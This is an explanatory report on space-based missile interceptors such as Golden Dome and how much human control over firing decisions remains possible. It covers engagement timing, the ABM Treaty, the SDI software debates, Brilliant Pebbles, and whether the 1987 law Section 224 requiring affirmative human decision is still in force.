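# Automated defence systems in space and human control under arms control treaties

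## How a defence in orbit works and what human control of it means

A space-based missile defence is a network of satellites that would detect a missile soon after launch and destroy it in flight with weapons already in orbit. The main weapon is the space-based interceptor, which usually destroys a missile by colliding with it. The United States has pursued the idea on and off since the 1980s, and it is now part of Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's programme to shield the country from missile attack. No such system is operational yet, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (2026), though the US administration wants a first demonstration by 2028.

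Such a defence poses a problem for arms control, the treaties and understandings by which states limit their weapons. An engagement (the use of a weapon against one selected target) might have to run from first detection to impact in little more than two minutes. Diplomats wrote most existing treaties for weapons that people aim and fire, and their governments expected to have time to talk. How much control people keep in that time depends on the stage of the engagement.

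### Orbits and phases of flight

A satellite's height determines how it moves over the ground. In low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, it circles the planet in about an hour and a half. In geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres above the equator, one circuit takes exactly as long as one turn of the Earth, so the satellite stays over the same spot. A sensor can see a burning rocket from that distance, but an interceptor would take far too long to come down. The US Space Force plans to put its interceptors in low orbit, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026).

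An interceptor in low orbit cannot stay over a particular missile base. It travels at more than seven kilometres a second while the Earth turns underneath it, so the one within reach of a launch site now will be some 1,500 kilometres away in 200 seconds, and another must by then have moved into its place. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives about 200 seconds as the time orbital motion takes to restore coverage. Keeping even one interceptor in range therefore requires a whole constellation, most of it over oceans or uninvolved countries at any given time.

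An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies in three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes on most current missiles. In the midcourse phase, the warhead and anything else the missile has released coast through space, for 20 to 30 minutes on the way from North Korea to the United States. The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute. The boost phase attracts designers of orbital defences because the missile is then bright, in one piece and usually still carrying its decoys.

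### One launch, from ignition to impact

Suppose North Korea launches one Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile whose engines burn for about 170 seconds. Infrared sensors on satellites register the heat of the exhaust, and software flags a source that is too hot and moves too steadily to be a wildfire or sunlight on cloud. The American Physical Society allows about 30 seconds for this. No person approves the detection or could make it faster by eye. Engineers influence it beforehand, when they choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches the launch sooner but produces more false alarms.

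Tracking software combines successive sightings of the missile into a path. After another 15 seconds or so it has a firing solution, an estimate of the missile's future position good enough to send an interceptor towards it. The estimate is still rough because the missile is gaining speed and may change direction partway up (engineers call this a dog-leg), and because the defenders do not know which city it is heading for. An operator can see the uncertainty on a display but cannot reduce it by hand.

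Identification is harder, and it is the step where a person can contribute most. The object might be an ICBM, a shorter-range missile, a rocket carrying a satellite, or a deliberate fake. The physicist Frederick Lamb, who chaired the American Physical Society's study, estimates in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) that a defence could fire automatically about 45 seconds after a solid-fuel rocket ignites, but would usually need at least another 30 seconds to establish that the rocket is an ICBM on an attack trajectory. The defence could therefore fire before anyone knows whether the rocket is a weapon. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, outline a boost-phase intercept in which deciding whether the rocket is hostile comes before determining its trajectory and firing. In practice these steps overlap, because the trajectory provides much of the evidence that a rocket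 is hostile.

Software can compare the rocket's brightness and acceleration with stored profiles of known missiles. A person may also know that a government announced a satellite launch last week, that a crisis is under way, or that one of the sensors has been malfunctioning. Even with that knowledge, people make mistakes. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. A hostile drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, the defenders did not fire, and three soldiers died.

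Fire control then assigns a weapon. The term covers the sensors, software and links that match a weapon to a target and guide the engagement. When only one missile is in the air, the main decision is how many interceptors to fire at it. If each has a probability *p* of hitting, and their failures are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* interceptors hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. According to a 2024 tally by the American Physical Society, the existing US ground-based system, which fires at warheads in midcourse, had hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If *p* is 0.55, the probability of at least one hit is about 80 per cent with two interceptors and about 96 per cent with four. The society warns that failures may well not be independent, because a shared design flaw or a single decoy could defeat every interceptor in the salvo.

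With hundreds of missiles in the air, the software must also assign interceptors to missiles and select which missiles to leave for later defences. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who work in the defence industry and support Golden Dome, think people would not have time to decide on each shot. People can still set priorities in advance, such as which cities to defend first and how many interceptors to hold back.

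A person or a machine then has to give permission to fire. The American Physical Society defines "decision time" as any extra time, after the first estimate of the trajectory, to check that the launch is real, identify the type of missile and sort out faults in the defence itself. In its estimates for the fastest response, decision time is zero and interceptors fire "almost automatically". The defender can wait, but then needs more interceptors in orbit, because an interceptor that leaves later cannot reach as far. Against one Hwasong-18, 30 seconds of decision time more than doubles the constellation required.

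One proposal would require permission even earlier. Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, simulated interceptors that launch as soon as the system identifies a threat, before it has determined the precise trajectory, and continually receive corrected aim points in flight. Launching earlier extends each interceptor's reach but means committing on less evidence, although the link that carries the corrections could in principle also carry an order to turn away.

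Permission requires more than speed. Somebody must also hold the authority before the event and know that they hold it. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the base detected them, could not establish their intent, and had nobody with the authority to act. The 17 nights left ample time to ask for permission, so speed was not the obstacle.

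A person can do almost nothing during the interception itself. The interceptor's rocket burns out and releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with its own sensor and thrusters, which must find the dim body of the missile beside its bright exhaust. By then the missile is moving at about six kilometres a second and still accelerating. The society's baseline design has to respond to changes within a tenth of a second, so nobody on the ground could steer it. A supervisor could at most call off the attack, and only if the kill vehicle can still receive messages. The kill vehicles of the present ground-based system have only a limited ability to receive them.

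The last step is to assess the result. If the first shot missed and time remains, the defence can fire again, a sequence that missile defenders call shoot-look-shoot. This requires knowing what the first shot did. The United States has put 22 small infrared sensors on commercial satellites to register the flash of a collision, but they cannot track anything and were not designed to tell a destroyed warhead from a destroyed decoy. In the boost phase, a collision may also stop the engines but leave the warhead intact, so that it falls short of its target and perhaps explodes in China, Russia or Canada. People have more room to make decisions at this step than at any since identification. They can decide whether to shoot again, whom to warn and, afterwards, from the recorded data, who was responsible.

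An orbital defence could also wait for the midcourse phase. Interceptors would then have perhaps 15 minutes to reach their targets, compared with less than three in the boost phase (Defense One, 2026). That is long enough for a person to approve a shot and possibly for one government to telephone another. But by then the missile may have released decoys, in which case the operator would be approving a shot at one of many similar-looking objects.

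### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Military writers classify these arrangements by the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval for each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system engages by itself and nobody can intervene in time. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, uses different terms for roughly the same categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The directive separately defines supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can step in and end an engagement.

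Whether a person on the loop can stop an attack in time depends on how long the interceptor flies. If an interceptor leaves at 45 seconds, and the last useful moment to hit the Hwasong-18 is about 165 seconds, the interceptor may fly for up to two minutes. A person in the loop would have no time to approve the shot, but a person on the loop would have up to two minutes to stop it, enough for the 30 seconds or more that Lamb wants for identification. So a boost-phase defence that could not wait for approval might still allow a veto. This estimate rests only on published timings, and it assumes a working link to the interceptor and a flight long enough to use the whole window. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Scientific American that nobody has released an architecture for Golden Dome. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its interceptors could be called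 off after launch.

How much control a veto or an approval provides also depends on how much thought the operator gives it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". States disagree over what legally counts as control, but it seems hard to dispute that an operator with five seconds and one screen contributes very little, even if they are formally in the loop.

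Most proposals for fast defence therefore rely on advance authorization. Before any target appears, a human issues an order that sets the conditions under which the system may engage. For an orbital defence, the order might specify a launch region, a period of hours or days, a type of trajectory and a maximum number of shots. The Department of Defense already has a similar requirement that its weapons complete engagements within a time and area consistent with commanders' intent, or else break off or request more input from an operator.

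Under the Pentagon's definitions, advance authorization does not put a human back in the loop. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if the operator has selected individual targets or a specific group, such as a particular flight of aircraft. An order to engage any ICBM rising from North Korea describes a general class of target, which does not qualify, so a system acting on that order alone would be an autonomous weapon.

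Israel's Home Front Command sends out warnings within seconds of a radar detection, with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the rules for "a machine in orbit" to be written and rehearsed in the same way. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because a mistaken interception may destroy another country's satellite launcher, while a false siren sends people to a shelter for some minutes. There also won't be thousands of real ICBM attacks to rehearse against.

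One system can also change category from day to day. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that the threat has accelerated, and what happens once an adversary learns what triggers the change. Some officers want much more automation. In La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* (2026), Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, calls for an automated network that responds in milliseconds.

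### Automation does not require machine learning

Automation means that a machine carries out a step without a person. One way to build such a machine is with machine learning, which *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025) describes as the development of algorithms that identify patterns and make predictions from data. Fixed rules can automate a step just as completely. The kill vehicle of the US ground-based system selects its target in space by comparing its infrared sensor data with stored information about how the warhead should look. Nobody approves that final choice, and the procedure does not require machine learning.

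Definitions of autonomy differ. Firlej and Taeihagh report that scholars often call simple mechanical responses "automatic" and complex rule-following "automated", and keep "autonomous" for machines with some ability to learn. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon without reference to learning. Firlej and Taeihagh also point out that a single weapon can be autonomous in one function and dependent in another. A precision-guided bomb may steer itself to a target that a person chose, while the South Korean SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire on its own. For a defence in orbit, it is therefore more useful to ask which steps run without a person than whether the whole system is autonomous.

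Machine learning could be used at several of those steps. In midcourse, it might help tell warheads from decoys by detecting differences in brightness, temperature or tumbling that engineers had not specified. In the boost phase, the American Physical Society says, it might speed up the estimate of a trajectory and the decision whether to fire, though the society calls these gains "as-yet-unquantified". Conventional optimization programs can assign interceptors to missiles without learning, but machine learning might find good assignments faster. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior US military leaders see a key role for artificial intelligence in Golden Dome's command and control.

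The obvious difficulty is data. A learning system needs examples, and an attacker has every reason to hide what its decoys look like. Tests of the ground-based system supply few good ones. Where testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. A classifier trained on such cases would learn an easy lesson that a competent enemy would never set. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega add that space offers few opportunities for training, and that the processors which sophisticated AI requires do not yet tolerate radiation well enough for reliable use in orbit. (The heavy computing could run on the ground, at the cost of depending on a link.)

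Fixed rules share part of this weakness, since a warhead inside a balloon will not match its stored description either. Learned systems are also harder to check before use. An inspector or a commander can read a rule and judge whether it is sensible, but they must infer a trained network's behaviour from tests, which may leave out the one case that matters. But the short time available limits human decision with either method, so a twenty-line program that fires at 45 seconds excludes a person as thoroughly as any neural network would.

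### What arms control has taken for granted

Arms control negotiators relied on three assumptions, and every case from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to Golden Dome challenges at least one of them.

Arms control treaties assumed that a responsible person or state decides to use force, though most do not state this. The ABM Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 place duties on states, but neither has a clause requiring a human to approve a shot. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega find that the legal frameworks for space still do not explicitly address rules of engagement for AI-controlled systems in orbit. A state remains responsible for its interceptors when it automates them, but identifying the person who decided to fire is harder. Under advance authorization, the candidates include the official who signed the order, the operator who was watching and the engineers who set the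 thresholds, and each could truthfully say that someone else made the choice about the particular missile.

They also assumed that there would be time to consult. One government can ask another what it has just launched, or give warning before it does something alarming. A boost-phase engagement leaves no time for this between detection and impact, and defending a satellite may leave little more. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that a weapon closing on a satellite in low orbit may allow only minutes for a response, so waiting for instructions from the ground could be disastrous. Governments would have to consult beforehand about the rules the machine will follow, or afterwards about what went wrong. Countries that neither fired the missile nor shot at it also have an interest in being consulted, since an intercepted warhead may come down on their territory.

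Finally, they assumed that others can see and count what a treaty limits. States check one another largely with their own satellites, radars and other sensors, known as national technical means. These are good at finding large objects such as silos and launchers. They can also find satellites, but the number of satellites may be a poor measure of the number of weapons. One orbiting platform might carry two interceptors, and an interceptor built to hit missiles could also serve as an anti-satellite weapon. Fire control is much harder to observe than satellites or interceptors. When the Space Force sought ideas for its interceptors in 2025, it listed fire control as a separate element, according to Defense Daily, and much of that element is software. A software update could switch a whole constellation from human approval to automatic fire without changing anything that a telescope or radar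 can measure.

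## The ABM Treaty, the Strategic Defense Initiative and the 1987 law on human decision

In the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's long-range missiles. The treaty limited interceptors, launchers and radars, which satellites can photograph, but not the software and orders that turn them into a working defence. While it lasted, neither side could lawfully put a missile defence into orbit, so neither had to decide how much of such a defence a machine should run. The issue arose anyway in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's research programme on missile defence. Congress responded in 1987 with a one-sentence law that probably still binds the Pentagon.

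### How the treaty worked

The two governments negotiated the treaty alongside limits on offensive weapons because they thought offence and defence were linked. If one country builds a defence, the other has a reason to build enough missiles to overwhelm it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the treaty with helping to make later cuts in both arsenals possible.

Article I of the ABM Treaty ruled out a defence of the whole national territory. Each side could keep a small local defence, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one area with 100 launchers. Article IV, as reprinted by the National Academies, also allowed each side up to 15 launchers for testing at agreed ranges. In Article V, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each side undertook not to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based,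 or mobile land-based".

Satellites cannot detect a weapon's development while it is still on paper, so the negotiators had to decide at what stage the ABM Treaty's ban on development would apply. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that it applied once a prototype moved from the laboratory to field tests. One reason he gave was the limits of national technical means, the satellites and other systems each side used to verify compliance.

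Article XII let each side check the other's compliance with national technical means. It also forbade both sides to interfere with those means or impede them by deliberate concealment, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative summarizes it. In May 1972 the Soviet delegation stated that national means were enough to identify the existing test ranges, according to negotiating statements that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. A Standing Consultative Commission handled doubts and complaints over months and years, a pace that suited the disputes it had. American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, in a place the treaty did not allow, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

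The ABM Treaty has no rule on who may order an interceptor to fire. It does mention automation in Article V, which bans "automatic or semi-automatic" systems for reloading launchers quickly. The ban was meant to prevent 100 launchers from firing many more than 100 interceptors. A fully automatic defence of Moscow or of a North Dakota missile field would have complied with the treaty if it had stayed within the treaty's numerical limits.

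By banning space-based missile defences, the treaty nevertheless removed the setting in which people would have had the least time to decide. A defence has to be overhead to hit missiles in their boost phase when they are launched from deep inside a continent, and Article V kept such defences out of orbit. Ground-based defences still required some hurried decisions. The American Sprint interceptor, which the army operated for a few months in the mid-1970s, was designed to hit warheads during their last seconds of flight. But Sprint was based in the United States and would have fired at objects already falling on the country, after many minutes of warning. An interceptor in orbit would have had to fire at a rocket rising over the Soviet Union, perhaps before anyone knew what it was.

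### The broad and the narrow reading

Supporters of SDI wanted to test parts of it in space, which Article V appeared to prohibit. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty permitted developing and testing defences that used new technologies. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, provided the legal argument for this interpretation, which became known as the broad reading.

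The dispute was over Agreed Statement D, one of the understandings attached to the treaty. It covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles", such as a laser used in place of an interceptor missile. If either side created such a system, the two sides would discuss specific limits and agree on them by amending the treaty.

On the narrow reading, Article V bans space-based defences of every kind. Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic missiles in flight, and then lists interceptor missiles, launchers and radars after the words "currently consisting of". The word "currently" implies that the list could change. On this reading, Statement D applies only to new kinds of fixed, land-based system, which Article V does not cover.

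Defenders of the broad reading treated the list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars as the definition. A laser is none of these, so in their view Article V does not cover it. They held that only Statement D does, and that it requires agreement before deployment but does not restrict development or testing. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supports this reading, calls the text "at best ambiguous" and argues that it plainly treats advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. It adds that under the narrow reading, engineers could not test space-based rockets under real conditions in space or experiment with ways to track enemy missiles just after launch.

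The narrow reading looks stronger. Article V contains no exception for new technology, and the word "currently" is hard to reconcile with the broad reading. The Heritage Foundation's example also fits the broad reading poorly, because a rocket that flies into a missile is much closer to the interceptors of 1972 than a laser is.

In practice the narrow reading prevailed. Within days of McFarlane's statement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. In May 1987 the House voted 262 to 159 against Duncan Hunter's amendment to strike a requirement of continued compliance from the defence bill, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > House > Vote 85*. The Los Angeles Times' *$299 Billion in Defense Funds OKd* reported that, for the 1989 fiscal year, Congress limited SDI tests to those already planned that fitted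 the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. Throughout, the lawyers argued about what engineers could build and where they could test it, but hardly discussed who would give the order to fire.

### Could anyone trust the software?

Computer scientists came closer to addressing the problem of control. A defence against a Soviet attack would have needed battle-management software to track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, and assign a weapon to each target within minutes. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined the SDI office's panel on this software and resigned in June 1985. He explained why in short essays titled *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

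Parnas began by explaining why testing is less reliable for software than for other engineered products. A bridge that has held a 40-tonne lorry will hold a 30-tonne one, because small changes in the load produce small changes in the stress. Testing a program gives no such assurance. A slightly different input can make it run a sequence of instructions that nobody has tested, and a large program has too many possible sequences to test them all. Programmers therefore rely on failures in actual use to find the remaining errors, which they then repair.

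Parnas saw several obstacles to writing reliable software for a strategic defence. The designers could not know how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, and the enemy would try to surprise them. Nor could they predict which satellites and communication links would survive into the battle. They could not test the system realistically, since that would take something like a full nuclear attack. The real battle would be over too soon for programmers to correct the software, or for people to intervene much at all. Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence or mathematical proofs of correctness to overcome these obstacles.

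He argued that nobody would ever have good grounds to rely on such a system, not that it was certain to fail. The United States would then have to keep its nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union, unable to assume that the defence would fail, would build more of its own, leading to the arms race that the ABM Treaty existed to prevent.

The rest of the panel reported in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group. Its members agreed with part of the criticism. They thought the contractors had chosen weapons and sensors first and left the software to be fitted around them, which could not be done in a tightly centralized design. They proposed a decentralized design in which each battle station, or small group of stations, would do most of its work alone and exchange little information with the others. Two stations might then fire at the same missile, but the designers could accept some wasted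 shots in return for simpler programs. If the stations were nearly independent, testing one would also give some evidence of how the whole system would perform, and the failure of one would not disable the rest.

Parnas replied that the group had assumed what it needed to show. He argued that stations would need one another's data to track and discriminate well, that the program for a single station would still be large, and that stations could affect each other in more ways than by sending messages. One might add that stations running the same program don't fail independently. If the enemy's decoys fool one copy, they will probably fool all of them, as with a salvo of identical interceptors.

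The Eastport design answers the objection that a central computer is too complicated and too easy to knock out, but it does little to address the lack of a realistic test. Congress had meanwhile asked its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment for a study, and their view was closer to Parnas's. In its 1988 report on SDI, the Office warned of a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The ABM Treaty made the testing problem worse for SDI's supporters, because on the narrow reading they could not test even the components in space.

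Decentralization also reduces human control, though this got less attention at the time. In a centralized defence, all the information passes through one place, where a person could approve shots. When each station works alone, nobody can approve its shots, and a human can act only by switching the stations on at the start or by responding after they have fired.

### Section 224

Section 224 of Public Law 100-180, the defence authorization act that Reagan signed on 4 December 1987, forbids every federal agency to "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development of" some command and control systems for strategic defence "in the boost or post-boost phase" against ballistic missiles. The ban covers systems that would permit the defence to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire" except by "affirmative human decision at ...". The full text, a single sentence, appears in the U.S.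 Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010).

It is not clear who proposed Section 224. Congress had been uneasy for some years. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, administration officials acknowledged that a boost-phase defence might have to act before anyone could reach the president, and Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden objected strongly. Section 224 looks like a response to that worry, but this is an inference. It became law in the same bill over which the House had fought about treaty compliance. In his signing statement (Reagan Library, 1987), Reagan welcomed the removal or softening of "objectionable provisions" on arms control and noted the $3.9 billion for SDI. Any explanation from the drafters would most likely be in the 976-page conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987).

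Section 224 forbids agencies to plan, fund or develop an automatic command system, but does not address a commander's use of one that already exists. It covers the boost phase and the post-boost phase, the few minutes after the main engines stop when the missile's upper stage releases its warheads one after another. It does not cover the midcourse or terminal phases. It also excludes weapons that defend satellites, because the threat has to be a ballistic missile, and jamming that does no damage.

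Congress defined none of the terms. It did not specify which rank counts as the "appropriate level of authority", how far ahead of a shot the decision may be made, or whether each target needs a separate decision. The provision sets no penalty and requires no reports. More surprisingly, it also has no waiver, although the section just before it let the president lift a ban on transferring SDI technology to the Soviet Union by certifying that a transfer served the national interest and peace.

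The meaning of "command and control systems" is also unclear. In 1987 the phrase suggested computers and communications that were separate from the weapons and gave them orders. If each interceptor carries its own sensors and its own rules for choosing a target, a lawyer could argue that the decision to fire is made in the weapon rather than in the command system. That argument seems poor, since the software would be doing the same work in a different place, but the wording allows it. Within two years of the law, the Pentagon was paying for a design of this type.

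### Brilliant Pebbles

Lowell Wood and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed the idea of Brilliant Pebbles in the later 1980s. Earlier plans had put interceptors in large orbiting "garages", which were expensive and made good targets. Wood proposed to scatter the interceptors singly. Each pebble would be a small satellite with its own sensors, computer and engine. There would be several thousand of them, though President George H. W. Bush's reduced plan of 1991 cut the number to about a thousand. The design followed the Eastport group's advice almost as far as possible, since each station held only one interceptor.

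A pebble would have been idle most of the time. After commanders on the ground sent an enabling order, it would detect the bright exhaust of a rising missile, estimate the missile's path, and calculate whether it could reach it in time. It would then select a target and fly into it without needing another message from the ground. All the pebbles would use the same selection rules so that they did not all pursue the same missile. In the Pentagon's current terms, the enabled constellation would have been an autonomous weapon acting under advance authorization.

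The enabling order was therefore the only human decision the design required, and public descriptions are vaguest about that order. The planned organization placed a commander in chief for strategic defence over the system, and authority to release weapons would presumably have come from the president or the secretary of defence. Because the constellation never flew, no commander had to settle whether a president could have delegated this authority in advance or how long the pebbles would have stayed enabled, and both questions remained open.

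Politics, money and the end of the Cold War stopped the programme. In the bill for the 1989 fiscal year, Congress limited funds for a space-based interceptor to $85 million and set aside at least $575 million for ground-based lasers and interceptors, the Los Angeles Times reported. Three flight tests between 1990 and 1992 failed or only partly succeeded. A lecture in the Heritage Foundation's *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* describes a plan for five years of demonstration, three years of engineering, a production decision in 2000 and a fully working system by 2006. By then the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and deployment would have broken the ABM Treaty on either reading.

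In 1992 the administration asked for $579 million for space-based interceptors. The Senate Armed Services Committee under Sam Nunn resisted, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act* urged the president to veto the defence bill unless it contained the money. Congress cut the programme back to research. The Clinton administration, which was more concerned about short-range missiles like those Iraq had fired in 1991, ended the programme in 1993. The pebbles' autonomy seems to have had little influence on these decisions, and nobody obtained a ruling on whether they complied with section 224.

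### Would advance authorization satisfy section 224?

Suppose a commander orders an orbital defence to engage any ICBM launched from North Korea during the next twelve hours, using at most four interceptors. A rocket appears in the third hour, and the system fires on it 45 seconds after ignition, without further approval.

On a strict reading, this breaks the law, because the commander delegated the decision to a machine, which selected this rocket and fired on it. Congress presumably intended section 224 to impose a real restriction, but it would forbid almost nothing if any earlier order were enough, since somebody has to switch on every weapon. The heading in the Code, "SDI Architecture To Require Human Decision Making", also suggests a requirement on how the system itself works.

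The text also supports the lenient reading. Section 224 does not require a decision on each target. In 1987 the threat was a Soviet attack with perhaps a thousand missiles or more, and nobody imagined officers approving interceptors one at a time. "An appropriate level of authority" suggests a senior person making one large decision, and to "initiate" fire may mean to open the battle. On that view, the twelve-hour order was the affirmative decision and the machine carried it out. Brilliant Pebbles would have complied with the law only under this reading.

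A defence that relies on a veto alone is hard to reconcile with either reading, because a system that fires unless a watching officer objects does so without an affirmative human decision. Yet a veto is the form of control that the timing of a boost-phase engagement might still allow. A designer could combine an enabling order beforehand with a veto during the interceptor's flight, but the enabling order alone would have to satisfy the law.

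The most defensible reading is probably in between. Under it, a person must decide to open fire in response to an attack, or to definite signs of one, and software may then assign the individual shots. An order given after satellites report a mass launch would meet this requirement. A short order in an acute crisis, limited to one region, might also meet it. A standing order that a headquarters renews every month in peacetime should not, because nobody would have judged an actual event. This reading fits both "affirmative" and "initiate", and it explains why Congress singled out the earliest phases of flight, where designers had most reason to leave the person out. However, no court appears to have ruled on this, and the Pentagon's lawyers could reasonably prefer the lenient reading.

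Because Section 224 uses the words "would permit", it also concerns what a system under development would allow, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. This matters for General Guetlein's plan for a Golden Dome command system with adjustable automation. On the strict reading, building the automatic setting for boost-phase shots would be unlawful even if it stayed switched off. On the lenient reading, building it would be lawful so long as a person had to select it.

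The choice between these readings affects how many satellites are needed, because the constellation must be larger to allow time for a decision. An agency that accepted the strict reading would have to buy the extra interceptors or give up on stopping the fastest missiles.

### After the treaty

According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave Russia and three other former Soviet republics notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty prevented a defence against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Russia called the decision "a mistake" but said it did not feel threatened. Nothing has replaced Article V, as governments have since drafted treaties against weapons in space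 but none has entered into force. States may therefore lawfully put interceptors without nuclear warheads into orbit.

The withdrawal did not affect section 224, which is domestic law and does not depend on the treaty. Whether section 224 is still in force has to be inferred from its text and later legislation. Congress repealed two related limits in 1996, but not section 224. One, from 1985, had required presidential certification and specific funding before any deployment of an SDI system. The other, section 226 of the 1987 act, had prohibited deployment of an ABM system without specific legal authority. Section 224 also has no expiry date, unlike the ban on certain anti-satellite tests in the same act, which expired on 1 October 1988.

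The August 2025 edition of the official U.S. Code no longer prints the sentence. It summarises section 224 in the past tense, as having "prohibited" the support of such systems. Editors cannot repeal a statute by shortening a note, and they mark repeals explicitly, including several from 2024 in neighbouring notes. They mark none here. The U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, in a copy that includes changes up to December 2025, also shows no repeal of section 224, although a few notes further down it lists a 1984 provision on the Pentagon's technical data and computers that Congress repealed that month. Congress has thus repealed old provisions around section 224 at least twice in two years and left it in place, whether deliberately or because nobody noticed it.

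A later law can also displace an earlier one without naming it, if the two cannot both be obeyed. The most likely candidate is an act of December 2017, which directs the Missile Defense Agency, subject to funding, to develop a space-based layer of interceptors for boost-phase defence "at the earliest practicable date". It also calls for a fire-control test bed that covers the whole sequence from detection to intercept. But it contains nothing on who decides to fire, and the agency could build such a layer with a human decision in it, at greater cost. Congress rewrote the U.S. Code's *National missile defense policy* in December 2025. The new text calls for a "next-generation missile defense shield" and drops an earlier commitment to rely on nuclear deterrence against large attacks by major powers, but it too contains nothing on human decision. American courts are reluctant to find a repeal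 by implication, and there is little in either text to support one.

Section 224 is therefore very probably still law, but it would be hard to enforce. A court would first have to find someone with standing to sue, so the most likely enforcers are the congressional committees that authorize the money, and they would need to examine the software. The section would also cover only part of today's programme. Defense Daily reports that the Space Force wants its interceptors to engage ballistic missiles in both the boost and midcourse phases, as well as gliding weapons. Section 224 would require a human decision for a command system that could fire by itself while the rocket's engines were burning, but not for one that waited until the warheads were coasting through space.

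## Golden Dome's space-based interceptors

The interceptors that section 224 would partly cover do not exist yet. Companies are developing prototypes for the US Space Force, and General Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has said that he may never order the finished weapon. He describes human control as a dial that operators could turn from no automation to full automation. Officials have apparently not said publicly who would turn it, or on what evidence. How much a person could do at any setting depends partly on the number of interceptors in orbit.

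### From the order to the first cuts

President Trump ordered Golden Dome on 27 January 2025. His order called for, "at minimum", large numbers of space-based interceptors able to hit missiles in the boost phase, as Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) note in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*. The Pentagon designed the existing homeland defence for a small attack by North Korea or Iran, but under the order Golden Dome is supposed to stop Russian and Chinese missiles too. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* supports this change and argues that cheaper launches and better sensors and computers have made a comprehensive shield far more feasible than it was in the 1980s.

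Between late 2025 and early 2026 the Space Force signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. It is running the work as a prize competition with four tests, or gates. Guetlein described them to reporters in August 2026, according to Defense Daily. At the first gate a company completes its design and tests components. At the second it builds hardware that can go into space, and at the third it proves that the hardware works there. The fourth requires the interceptor to work with the rest of Golden Dome. Guetlein's short descriptions do not mention testing how a person would approve or stop a shot, although the fourth gate might cover it.

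Flight tests begin in 2027. Each team that passes the second gate will receive $126 million, and the first to pass will receive another $40 million, according to Bloomberg figures in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Space Force wants a demonstration by 2028, and the Pentagon will decide on production only after the last gate.

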